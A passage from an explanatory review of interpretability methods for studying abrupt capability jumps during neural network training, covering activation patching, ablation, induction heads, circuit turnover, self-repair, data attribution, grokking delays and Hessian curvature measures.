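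A patch between networks can also do damage just because the two networks store information differently. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this. The researchers patched one checkpoint with the internal state that another had computed on a sum with the opposite carry, then subtracted the effect of patching in the state that the other checkpoint had computed on the original sum, which leaves the effect of the carry. The test was small, with 15 usable pairs of problems, and gave no sign that the two checkpoints represented carries differently.

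### Four comparisons

Suppose a network gives the right token a probability of 0.01 without a certain head at both checkpoints, and the head raises the token's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). At the later checkpoint the head adds 5, raising the probability to 0.60. If the head's mechanism is new, the head added nothing at the earlier checkpoint. If the mechanism has been growing steadily, the head might already have added 4, for a probability of 0.36. If a single wrong token takes nearly all the remaining probability, the network's top prediction changes from wrong to right in both cases.

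| Intervention | New mechanism | One mechanism, growing steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the head after the jump | 0.60 falls to 0.01 | 0.60 falls to 0.01 |
| Ablate the head before the jump | 0.01 stays at 0.01 | 0.36 falls to 0.01 |
| Patch the later head into the earlier checkpoint | 0.01 rises to 0.60 | 0.36 rises to 0.60 |
| Patch the earlier head into the later checkpoint | 0.60 falls to 0.01 | 0.60 falls to 0.36 |

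Ablating the head after the jump gives the same result whether the network reorganized internally or a thresholded readout hid gradual progress. Patching the later head into the earlier checkpoint also brings that checkpoint up to 0.60 in both cases. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers measure how much the head already contributed before the jump, either by ablating it in the earlier checkpoint or by patching the earlier head into the later checkpoint.

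How large an ablation's effect looks depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The contribution of the faint copying head described earlier grew from 1 to 8. Ablating it before the jump lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.03 to 0.01, which is easy to dismiss, and does not change exact-match accuracy. But the ablation lowers the log-odds by 1 before the jump and by 8 after it, so the head was already contributing before the jump. A researcher could confirm this by multiplying the earlier head's contribution by 8. If the network then gets the answer right, the jump came from the head getting stronger and not from a new computation.

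Few studies run the backward patch. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) describes a carefully designed one. In each of 13 training runs, the researchers took the checkpoint at which an ability formed and replaced one component's weights with its weights from just before that checkpoint, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They repeated this for four components in turn. They chose the checkpoints by a mechanical rule before seeing any results, and after each test they restored the later weights and verified that the original outputs returned.

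A successful patch also does not show that the network uses the patched component in normal operation. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), restoring part of the second layer's attention was enough to recover a network's ability to copy the last item of a sequence. But ablating that layer's attention barely affected this ability, because the first layer had already supplied the answer. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patching with ablation, tests on inputs not used to find the component, and control patches of unrelated values.

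### Copying attention from the next checkpoint

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the forward patch to language models trained on ordinary text. It uses Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random starts for each size. Each run has 154 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart for most of training.

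Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying task, the prompt contained a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. In the repetition task, the model had to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the text, by predicting "tion" after "atten". In the pattern completion task, it had to give the next entry of a numbered list. In the indirect object identification task, a sentence mentioned Mary and John, described John giving something away, and stopped where "Mary" should come.

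Baherwani and colleagues counted a task as learned if the model gave the right token the highest probability at the end of training, then looked for the first checkpoint where it did so. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to copy, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though models of the same size learned at very different times. In the runs they plotted, the probability of the right token stayed very low until the last checkpoint before success, then rose steeply.

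They then ran the prompt through the first successful checkpoint and recorded every head's attention pattern. Next they ran it through the preceding checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the recorded one. The head still copied the information its earlier weights selected, but from the positions it attended to in the later checkpoint. They did this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the patch raised the probability of the correct token.

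Patching the 16 highest-ranked heads together recovered most of the gap between the two checkpoints, and patching fewer recovered less. For copying, the important heads included the two parts of an induction circuit, one head that had learned to attend to the previous token and one that had learned to attend to the token to be copied. The task needed both heads, and both had spread their attention almost evenly at the earlier checkpoint.

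The example head for indirect object identification developed differently. Before the jump, the last position already gave much of its attention to a name, "John". Afterwards, it gave most of its attention to "Mary". The change looks more like a correction to a working head than the formation of a new one, and patching succeeds in either case.

### How much the forward patch proves

Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads because patching each one raised the probability of a particular token, and then patched all 16 on the same prompt. The selection alone therefore made some recovery likely. Sixteen heads are also a large share of a small network. The Pythia model with 70 million weights has 48 heads, while the one with 410 million has 384. A stricter test would choose the heads on one set of prompts, patch them on another, and compare the result with patching 16 heads chosen at random.

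An appendix partly addresses this by repeating the selection on different prompts, for the seven runs of the largest model that could copy on every prompt tried. Two prompts shared on average about 6 of their 16 heads, against one or two expected by chance. The run with the most overlap shared 10, and the run with the least shared 2, which is hardly better than chance. So most of these models probably have a common copying mechanism, but on average more than half of the heads selected on one prompt were not selected on another.

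The researchers used single prompts because the moment of success varied between prompts within the same task. They suggest that a network may suddenly learn how to copy but gradually learn when to copy. The variation between prompts makes accuracy averaged over many prompts rise more gradually than accuracy on any one prompt.

Baherwani and colleagues also present the steep rise in probability as an answer to the claim that jumps come from discontinuous metrics. But a continuous measure can also jump while the scores behind it grow at a constant rate, as in the verb example. Whether this objection applies depends on when the jump came. A steadily rising attention score gives an abruptness ratio of about 1.3, as calculated earlier, so a jump that began at step 50,000 would last about 65,000 steps and could not fit between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Something inside the network must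 therefore have sped up in late jumps. For jumps near step 1,000, the checkpoints are too far apart to rule out steady growth.

This argument for a sudden change depends only on the curves, because the patch would succeed whether the attention patterns had formed within 100 steps or over 50,000. The patch shows that the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns, since its other parts could already turn those patterns into the right answer. Patching the earlier patterns into the later checkpoint, and ablating the same heads in the earlier one, would show how far the patterns had developed before the jump.

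### Supplying the right attention from the start

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks that have one. In the linear-map task, a one-layer transformer with eight heads receives 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1), and a fixed table, A, lists which three inputs each output needs.

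The total loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus, and at each step the loss on one output bit dropped to nearly zero. In one example, two heads spread their attention almost evenly at training step 2,500 and concentrated it on the right inputs by training step 3,000. Networks with other random starts learned the outputs in a different order and at different times.

The researchers then trained the network with a constant bonus added, before the softmax, to the attention score of every input that an output needed, as listed in A. With this attention bias, the network learned smoothly and almost at once. The effect was clearest when each output depended on eight inputs instead of three. A network without the bias made almost no progress on that version in 10,000 steps, while one with the bias finished learning in under 1,000.

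The difficulty of finding the pattern probably explains the difference. There are 560 ways to choose 3 inputs out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8, but only one way to choose all 16. Networks could learn the sparsest and densest tables and had the most trouble with those in between. With 32 inputs, they failed on almost everything except outputs that needed one input or all of them.

In a second task, the network had to predict the next state of a row of coloured cells, where each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous state. Longer rows multiplied the length of the plateau, and with 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 steps. With an attention bias, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

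These experiments agree with Gopalani and Hu's finding that attention is the bottleneck, but they are less informative about whether attention forms suddenly. The linear map consists of parity problems, the task on which Barak and colleagues found weights moving towards the relevant inputs long before the error fell. The attention scores could be drifting in the same way at step 2,500 even though the attention pattern is almost even, because small differences between scores barely show after the softmax.

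Baherwani and colleagues also found that more heads lowered the final loss on both tasks, perhaps because each head searches for the pattern separately. An MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a fixed learned mixture of positions, learned the linear map about ten times as fast as the transformer but did worse on the coloured cells. Repetition tended to appear earlier in 160-million-weight language models that were first trained on artificial sequences, but there were only four random starts and no consistent effect on pattern completion.

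### A circuit that keeps changing

All four comparisons need a candidate mechanism, which researchers often find by studying the finished network. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* gives reason to doubt that a mechanism found this way caused the jump. The study follows subject–verb agreement in ten Pythia models with 410 million weights and one with a billion.

A model got credit for a pair of sentences only if it preferred the right verb in both, for example "is" after "The guard near the doctors" and "are" after "The guards near the doctors". At step 512, every model still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, and none scored above 2 per cent. The median accuracy of the smaller models was 96.9 per cent by step 2,000 and 91.7 per cent at the end of training.

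To measure what a component contributes, the researchers used the agreement gap G, the average of ln(probability of the right verb / probability of the wrong verb). From it they computed two quantities:

necessity = (G − G after mean ablation) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after swapping) / (G − G with the other subject)

Swapping replaces the component's activations with those from the sentence whose subject has the opposite number. The last term is the gap when the whole sentence is changed in that way. The final circuit of the larger model consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. G was 3.48 before any intervention. Ablating the circuit lowered G to 0.76, giving a necessity of 78 per cent. Swapping the circuit's activations lowered G to −2.29, while changing the subject itself lowered it to −3.48, giving a sufficiency of 83 per cent.

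The next table tracks the larger model. Each head's score is the smaller of its necessity and sufficiency. The last column gives the estimated number of neurons at the subject position needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50 per cent.

| Step | Head 7, layer 15 | Head 2, layer 15 | Head 7, layer 13 | Subject neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | 3.5% or less | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% | 83 |
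| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% | 31 |

Agreement was nearly perfect throughout this table, but the head that carried the subject's number to the verb changed, and the circuit shrank to a small fraction of its early size. The neurons gradually switched from one head to the other. None of the smaller models had the same top three heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000, and the top head changed in six of the ten.

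At step 2,000, heads other than the finished model's layer-13 head were carrying the subject's number. Ablating the layer-13 head at that step would have almost no effect, which might wrongly suggest that agreement did not yet depend on attention heads carrying the subject's number. The candidate for a test of the jump should therefore come from the first checkpoint after the jump.

When one head replaces another, the computation also stays mostly the same, since both heads carry the subject's grammatical number to the place where the verb comes. The early heads took the number almost entirely from the subject, though, while the late one also read part of it from the preposition, where other neurons had copied it. Tigges and others, cited by Biderman and colleagues, likewise found the same high-level mechanisms across checkpoints and model sizes.

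Behaviour may reveal little about changes inside a model. One of the smaller models had a spike in training loss around step 83,000. None of the 12 neurons that had carried agreement at step 50,000 was among the 30 that carried it at the end of training, but the model's agreement accuracy did not fall.

Two other studies found similar turnover. In *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), the loss on individual elements of programming languages settled within the first 4 per cent of training, but the set of neurons responsible kept changing throughout. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), three heads in the same layer were each prominent at a different stage of training for one task. By step 32,000, removing either of the two heads that had been important earlier improved the result. The number of components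 needed for 80 per cent of the effect fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at the end.

In the agreement study, the method is weakest before the jump, when G is close to zero and dividing by it gives unstable numbers. The researchers therefore left the earliest checkpoints out of their ranking of heads. But one of the two comparisons that could separate the explanations requires ablating a mechanism before the jump. The unnormalized drop in log-odds avoids the division, though when the mechanism is faint, it takes many test sentences to distinguish the drop from noise.

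### Compensation by other components

Removing a component often reduces a network's performance by less than the component contributed, because other components partly compensate. This effect, called self-repair, complicates any comparison across a jump, since a mechanism may look unimportant after the jump only because other components can replace it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated one were already counteracting it in the intact network. The more natural interpretation is that they are backups that switch on when the main component fails. Suppose that a head adds 8 to the log-odds of the right answer and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 3. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the log-odds fall by 5 rather than 8, and the neuron seems to have compensated for the loss.

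To test whether backup components switch on past some threshold, researchers asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers shifted the activation of these neurons in steps, instead of deleting them, from the value for a true statement to the value for the matching false one. At each step, they measured the contribution of later components. The contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat until the shift reaches some level, then rise. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 changed in proportion to the shift, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. A straight line fitted to the results at three shift sizes predicted the results at two sizes in between fairly well. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test in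 the circuit for indirect object identification also responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal. The evidence for larger models comes from one task and one answer position, and the responses stopped being proportional when the shift went beyond the natural range.

If this account is right, the opposing components can grow during training, as other components do. A head could contribute equally at two checkpoints but look less important at the later one because an opposing component had formed in between. Ablating several components together helps expose such relations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the main components, then measures how much more the loss of each remaining one affects the network.

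### Values that the network never produces

Zero ablation assumes that an output of zero carries no information, but zero is not necessarily a neutral value for a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

Setting a neuron's activation to 0 can fail to remove its signal, as the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues shows. On this scale, +1 is the neuron's normal value for the current input, −1 is its value for the input with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. If a neuron's activation is 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, setting the activation to 0 on a true statement is a dose of −2, which pushes the signal further towards "false" than any false statement does.

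The dose from zero ablation also changes between checkpoints. If the same neuron gave 2.2 for true statements and 1.8 for false ones before the jump, zero ablation would be a dose of −10, far outside the range that occurs in normal use. This might disrupt the answer badly and so suggest that the neuron mattered before the jump, when it barely distinguished true statements from false ones. Setting the neuron to the midpoint of its two values for each pair of inputs would give a dose of 0 at every checkpoint.

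The choice of intervention does not always change the conclusion. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 Small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that the first-layer MLP ranked first whether the researchers set activations to zero, set them to their mean, or replaced them with activations from another input.

### Different circuits, same computation

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits can differ a good deal when the computation does not, so a difference between the circuits found at two checkpoints may not indicate a new mechanism. They gave five Pythia models a copying task with random words, varying only how common the words were in the training text. To find the circuits, they used an algorithm that removes the connections between components one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. They repeated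 the search three times for each condition.

The 75 resulting circuits contained different connections, even when the search was repeated with equally common words. But connections found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In every model with more than 70 million weights, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the search algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

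They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. In those networks, the circuits differed in both what they did and how they were connected.

Studying a jump therefore requires extracting several circuits at each checkpoint to measure how much they vary when the network has not changed. New connections in a circuit extracted after the jump are evidence of a new mechanism only if the difference from earlier circuits exceeds that variation and the connections found before the jump cannot reproduce the later network's behavior.

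## Moving the jump by changing architecture or data

Ablation and patching show what a network uses at a saved checkpoint. To find out what causes a jump, researchers can change the network's architecture or training data, retrain it, and see whether the jump comes at a different time. If a mechanism causes the jump, anything that makes the mechanism form earlier or later should move the jump by a matching amount.

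Suppose an attention head forms at step 10,000 and a score jumps at step 10,500. After a change to the architecture, the head forms at step 6,000. If the head causes the jump, the score should now jump at about step 6,500. If the score still jumps at step 10,500, the cause is something else.

This test can link a jump to a mechanism, but it does not show how fast the mechanism formed. If the hidden score in the verb example rose twice as fast, attention on the subject would pass one half at about step 3,450 instead of step 6,900. The jump would move with it, even though the score would still grow steadily.

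### Ruling out a change in all learning

A change aimed at one mechanism may speed up or slow down everything the network learns. To check for this, researchers can also track a comparison skill that doesn't use the mechanism. If the jump moves from step 10,000 to step 6,000 and the comparison skill moves from step 4,000 to step 2,400, a general speed-up explains both, since each arrives in 60 per cent of its original time. If the comparison skill stays at step 4,000, the effect is specific to the skill that jumps.

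Researchers can also vary the size of the change. A larger change would also produce a larger general speed-up, so this helps most when a theory predicts how the jump's timing depends on the size of the change. For sparse attention, Zucchet and colleagues predict that the plateau is about B times shorter when a relevant vector appears B times.

Removing the mechanism completely is a stronger test, because a network that only learns more slowly should still jump eventually. The training run must be long enough to distinguish a late jump from no jump. Penalizing syntactic attention in BERT prevented the jump in grammatical ability throughout a long run, but it also raised the loss.

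### The jump in in-context learning

The best-known use of the timing argument concerns in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues define as a model's improvement at predicting tokens as it reads further into a text. They measured it with a score:

in-context learning score = loss on the 500th token − loss on the 50th token

The score is an average over many texts. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra context. The score has no cutoff, so it reflects partial improvement.

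"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports on 34 transformers, each trained once. Some had one to six layers, with or without multi-layer perceptrons, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion weights. In models with more than one layer, the gain from context was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 in a narrow window, and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

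Three other things changed in the same window. Induction heads formed, as measured by how much attention each head gave to the correct position in a repeated random sequence. The loss curve had a bump, where the loss fell more steeply than before or after. Olsson and colleagues also tracked each model's losses on 10,000 fixed tokens and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. The path of each model turned sharply in this plot.

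The changes in individual predictions also fit induction. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A general speed-up in learning would not obviously make particular predictions worse.

Co-occurrence is weaker evidence in the largest models, which had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, at roughly doubling intervals. At most one checkpoint falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the range Olsson and colleagues give for the window. The small models had 200 checkpoints each, but their jump, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, overlapped with the increase in learning rate over the first 1.5 billion. The learning rate can't be the whole cause, since the one-layer models had no such jump.

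Olsson and colleagues raise a more serious objection. The models may have learned in this window to use one layer's output in another, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at the same time. In-context learning could then improve together with induction heads without depending mainly on them.

### Letting a single layer form the circuit

To move the jump, Olsson and colleagues changed how attention works. A head's attention depends on how well a query from the current position matches a key from each position it can attend to. In an ordinary induction circuit, an earlier layer has to add information about "cat" to the key at "sat", so a one-layer model cannot form an induction head.

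The "smeared key" design removes this obstacle by blending the keys of neighbouring positions:

new key at position j = w × (key at j) + (1 − w) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own w, between 0 and 1. When w is close to 0, the key at "sat" is almost entirely the key for "cat", and the second "cat" in the text can match it directly.

If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should jump, and deeper models with smeared keys might jump earlier. If induction heads are one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the original time. Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys alongside ordinary models of the same size. The one-layer model with smeared keys jumped, while the ordinary one did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys jumped earlier than the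 ordinary one.

The one-layer model jumped even though it had no earlier attention layer to draw on, which is also evidence against the objection that the jump comes from layers learning to work together. This agrees with the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, in which the plateau remained even with a perfect first layer.

Smeared keys might help a model in other ways, though, because they let any head use the previous word for any purpose. Olsson and colleagues did not report a comparison skill for this experiment. They could also have fixed w at several values and checked whether the jump came earlier as w fell.

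### How much depends on induction heads

Moving the jump shows that the circuit matters, but not how much in-context learning depends on it. Olsson and colleagues measured this by removing individual heads from the small models at test time. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the jump to the end of training.

The evidence is weaker for models with MLPs. An MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, so the effect of removing one head may not equal its contribution. One induction head in a six-layer model with MLPs had the opposite effect on the score, which the researchers could not explain. They had no ablations for the large models.

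For those models they relied on three indirect arguments. First, some heads in the 13-billion-weight model that copied random sequences also did more abstract work. One followed a text across English, French and German, and another learned an invented rule for labelling pairs of words, giving about 65 per cent of its attention to correct examples. Second, in small models they could see from the weights how induction heads operate, and they found no plausible alternative source of in-context learning. Third, their measurements looked alike from the smallest models to the largest, with no sign that the mechanism changed in between.

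The table gives Olsson and colleagues' own grades for each line of evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. A dash means they gave no grade.

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with perceptrons | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear in the same window | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys move both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
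| Removing heads | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| Heads that do abstract work | – | – | Plausibility |
| Mechanism worked out from weights | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Continuity from small to large | – | – | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They rated the evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something, as strong and causal in both kinds of small model. They also warned that the evidence is better for the moment of the jump than for the end of training, because the score could stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes. The model's loss on the 50th token keeps improving, and the model may need additional mechanisms to keep the same gain over that lower loss.

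### Changing the training examples

Data can move a jump without any change to the architecture. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimated how much each training example contributed to an induction head. It used influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight in training, and restricted the calculation to the head's own weights. The most influential tenth of examples accounted for up to half the total influence. Many of these examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of repeated characters.

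They then retrained Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million weights, with the original data order and random seeds. Deleting the most influential examples in the window where the heads form, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random examples, to control for the amount of data, had little effect.

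The researchers also measured factual recall for comparison. Adding influential data barely changed the models' recall of facts or their general language loss. The in-context learning score worsened after deletions and improved after duplications, as it should if induction heads contribute to it. But repetitive text might also teach a model to use context in other ways, and the researchers accept that hidden common causes remain possible.

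The heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers deleted or duplicated examples, so these changes mainly affected when the jump happened. Influential examples were also spread evenly through the run. Both findings fit the "steady accumulation" the researchers propose, in which the circuit forms once the model has seen enough tokens.

Their experiment with 95 per cent of the examples masked is harder to reconcile with that account. If the jump depended on the number of tokens seen, the head should have developed about 20 times more slowly, yet its score still rose noticeably. A random 5 per cent of a batch gives a noisier estimate of the same average correction, so the number of training steps may matter more than the number of examples.

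### When the network responds to an example

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* whether data has the same effect throughout training. Their measure of influence depends on how the losses on two examples vary together when the weights fluctuate around a checkpoint. If the losses tend to fall together, learning from one example should help with the other.

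They model a jump as a switch between two sets of weights, an old solution and a new one. If the network is equally likely to be near either, the losses of examples that differ between the solutions move together strongly. This adds a term to their covariance (a measure of how strongly they vary together):

p(1 − p) × (change in loss on the first example) × (change in loss on the second)

Here p is the probability of the new solution. If the loss on both examples falls by 4, the term is 0.16 at p = 0.01, 4 at p = 0.5 and 0.16 again at p = 0.99. Influence should therefore peak during a jump. In a small network that learned to classify living things, the example "dog" helped the network learn about "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, then hindered that learning while it was separating mammals from birds.

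A peak in influence alone doesn't show whether a change was sudden or steady. In the verb example, the hidden score rises steadily, but the loss is most sensitive to it near step 6,000. If random fluctuations in the score had the same size throughout training, the covariance between the losses on two such sentences would be about 680 times as large at step 6,000 as at step 2,000. When Lee and colleagues retrained a small Pythia model with a checkpoint every 100 steps, the induction heads' scores began to rise just before the influence did, so the peak gave no early warning.

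Their training intervention provides better evidence. They trained a transformer with 3 million weights for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by 4 during one 500-step window. They counted a token as an induction token if it completed a two-token sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The window was different in each of six runs, and an unaltered run served as the control. All runs had the same starting weights and data order.

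| Window with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| None | Form at about step 7,000 |
| Before step 1,500 | Form later, or do not form stably |
| Steps 2,000 to 2,500 | Similar timing to the control |
| Steps 4,000 to 4,500, and 5,000 to 5,500 | Strengthen rapidly during the window, as early as step 5,000 |

Simple accumulation does not predict this pattern. Giving the tokens four times their usual weight for 500 steps adds about 1,500 steps' worth of signal, which should make the jump come earlier by about the same amount in every window. The product of two weights predicts the same shift, because its logarithm rises at a constant rate during the wait. Something else in the network must change between the windows to make early doses harmful. Early in training, the extra weight may teach the network to predict these tokens from common word pairs, which would reduce the benefit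 of an induction head.

The dependence on timing is compatible with the earlier finding that influential examples from any part of the run work when moved into the window where the heads form. That experiment varied the examples and kept the window fixed, while Lee and colleagues varied the window. Together, the results suggest that useful examples are always available but that the network can use them only after earlier changes, which may be gradual. Lee and colleagues used a single random start for the intervention, so other runs might have different windows. They also did not track a comparison skill.

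### Weight norm and the grokking delay

The size of a network's weights also affects when grokking occurs. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained a small perceptron to add numbers modulo 59. They measured weight size by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, and dated grokking to the first step at which test accuracy reached 90 per cent. In ordinary training the norm at that step was about 55, and it varied by only 1 to 2 per cent when they doubled the share of pairs used for training.

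This could mean that grokking requires a particular norm. To test that, they waited until the network had memorized its training pairs, then rescaled all its weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. They described that value by ρ, its ratio to the natural norm at grokking. The network learned to generalize at every norm they tried for this task, but the time it took followed a steep curve:

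time to grok ∝ e^(αρ), with α about 7.6

At this rate, raising the held norm by a tenth of its natural value slightly more than doubles the delay. The table gives the median over 16 random starts.

| Held norm relative to natural norm (ρ) | Steps to grok, learning rate 0.001 | Steps to grok, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
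| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The formula closely fitted the delays at nine values of ρ from 0.85 to 1.25. At ρ = 1.30, the delay was about 0.7 times the predicted value. For four tasks with moduli from 41 to 71, a shared α of 7.5 fitted the results for ρ between 0.85 and 1.15, though separate estimates of α for each task fell from 7.9 to 7.1 as the modulus grew. With a modulus of 31, the network did not grok in the available time at ρ = 0.85, perhaps because such small weights could not easily represent the solution.

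At a learning rate of 0.001 and ρ = 1.30, no run generalized within 20,000 steps, and Truong and colleagues had earlier concluded from this that a high norm blocked grokking. When they trained for longer, every run generalized, so grokking had only been delayed.

Two controls support the claim that the held norm causes the delay. Rescaling the weights to their natural norm after every step caused almost no delay, so the rescaling itself was not the cause. Changing the norm once and then releasing it moved grokking by only about 15 per cent, because training soon restored the norm.

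They also argue that weight decay cannot reproduce the delays above the natural norm, but they compared only decay strengths of 1 or more. With a weaker decay of 0.3, they report grokking at a norm of about 63, the same as at ρ = 1.15. They may therefore understate how much the high-norm runs overlap with weakly regularized ones.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, attribute the timing of the jump to the effective learning rate instead. For optimizers such as Adam, this is the learning rate divided by the weight norm, so larger weights make each step smaller relative to the weights. They trained a one-block transformer on addition modulo 117 with its weight norm held fixed, and raised the learning rate at different points. Raising it to 0.01 triggered grokking even after several hundred thousand steps, while raising it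 to 0.001 did not.

This account alone doesn't explain the results of Truong and colleagues. The run with ρ = 1.30 and a learning rate of 0.008 had about 5 times the effective learning rate of the run with ρ = 0.85 and a learning rate of 0.001, but took 11 times as long to grok. The two accounts may apply to different networks. Dividing by the norm gives an exact equivalent only when rescaling the weights leaves the outputs unchanged, and the perceptron's outputs depend on the size of its weights.

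Normalization layers, which rescale values inside a network, weaken the link between weight size and output. In a one-layer attention model with these layers, holding any one group of weights at a higher norm delayed grokking by at most about a factor of two. Without the layers, the exponential law returned, with an α of about 15. On the parity task that Barak and colleagues studied, holding the norm high caused the same delays as weak weight decay, so that part of the result is less general.

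The delay law describes when the network generalizes, but not how the generalizing method forms. When Truong and colleagues held the total norm fixed, the network still generalized, so grokking does not require the drop in total weight that Nanda and colleagues saw during cleanup. Measuring the excluded loss in Truong's networks would show whether a high norm slows the formation of the dial method or keeps a finished method hidden for longer. A similar check in the experiments of Lyle and colleagues would be whether waiting longer before raising the learning rate shortens the time between the increase and the jump, as it should if the network makes hidden progress during the wait.

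## Sudden changes in weight movement and curvature

Truong and colleagues rescaled a network's weights and saw grokking happen earlier or later. Researchers can also measure how fast the weights move and the curvature of the loss around them, without changing training. These measurements don't require knowing how the network does its task, so they can also be used to study jumps that nobody has explained.

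If a new mechanism forms quickly, some weights have to move quickly, so a burst of movement should coincide with the jump. If one mechanism improves steadily behind a thresholded readout, the weights should move during the jump much as they did before it. This reasoning applies less well to the curvature of the loss, which can spike even when the weights move at a constant rate.

### Speed, distance and curvature

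The update at step t is the weights after the step minus the weights before it. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions.

| Quantity | What it describes | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Length of each update | Subtract the weights at successive steps |
| Direction | Cosine similarity between two updates (1 means the same direction) | Same |
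| Distance from start | Length of the total change since initialization | Subtract the initial weights |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue, or sharpness | Curvature in the steepest direction | Multiply a random vector by the Hessian repeatedly, rescaling it each time |
| Hessian trace | Sum of all the curvatures | Average v·Hv over random vectors v with entries of +1 and −1 |
| Hessian rank | Number of directions in which the loss curves | Count the eigenvalues above a cutoff |

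For a model with 124 million weights, the full Hessian would take up about 60 petabytes. Researchers avoid writing it down by multiplying it by one vector v at a time, which needs only two gradients:

Hv ≈ (gradient at θ + εv − gradient at θ) / ε

Here θ is the list of weights and ε is a small number. Repeated multiplication finds the largest eigenvalue because the component along its direction grows faster than the others. If the next eigenvalue is half as large, its component shrinks about a thousandfold relative to the largest one in ten multiplications.

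The rank is the least reliable of these quantities because counting eigenvalues above a cutoff is a thresholded readout. If twenty eigenvalues drift from 0.009 to 0.011, a cutoff of 0.01 makes the rank jump by twenty. When most of the curvature is positive, the squared trace of H divided by the trace of H² is a continuous substitute. Unlike the local learning coefficient, neither measure accounts for directions in which the loss curves only at higher order.

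### Bursts and spikes from a single mechanism

In the network with two weights, the weights move in a burst, so their rate of change is not steady. But if they start equal, they move in a straight line, always in the same direction. The curvature also changes. With s as the product of the weights, the Hessian's eigenvalues are then 3s − 1 and 1 − s, so its trace rises from 0 to 2 during the jump without any new mechanism.

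Curvature can spike without any burst of movement. In the verb example, suppose a single weight sets the hidden score. The score rises steadily, so the weight moves at a constant speed. The curvature of the loss with respect to the score is about −0.5 at step 4,000, peaks at about 2.3 near step 7,000, and falls below 0.01 by step 10,000. The spike comes from the softmax and the logarithm in the loss. Steady improvement therefore predicts no burst of movement, but it doesn't rule out a spike in curvature.

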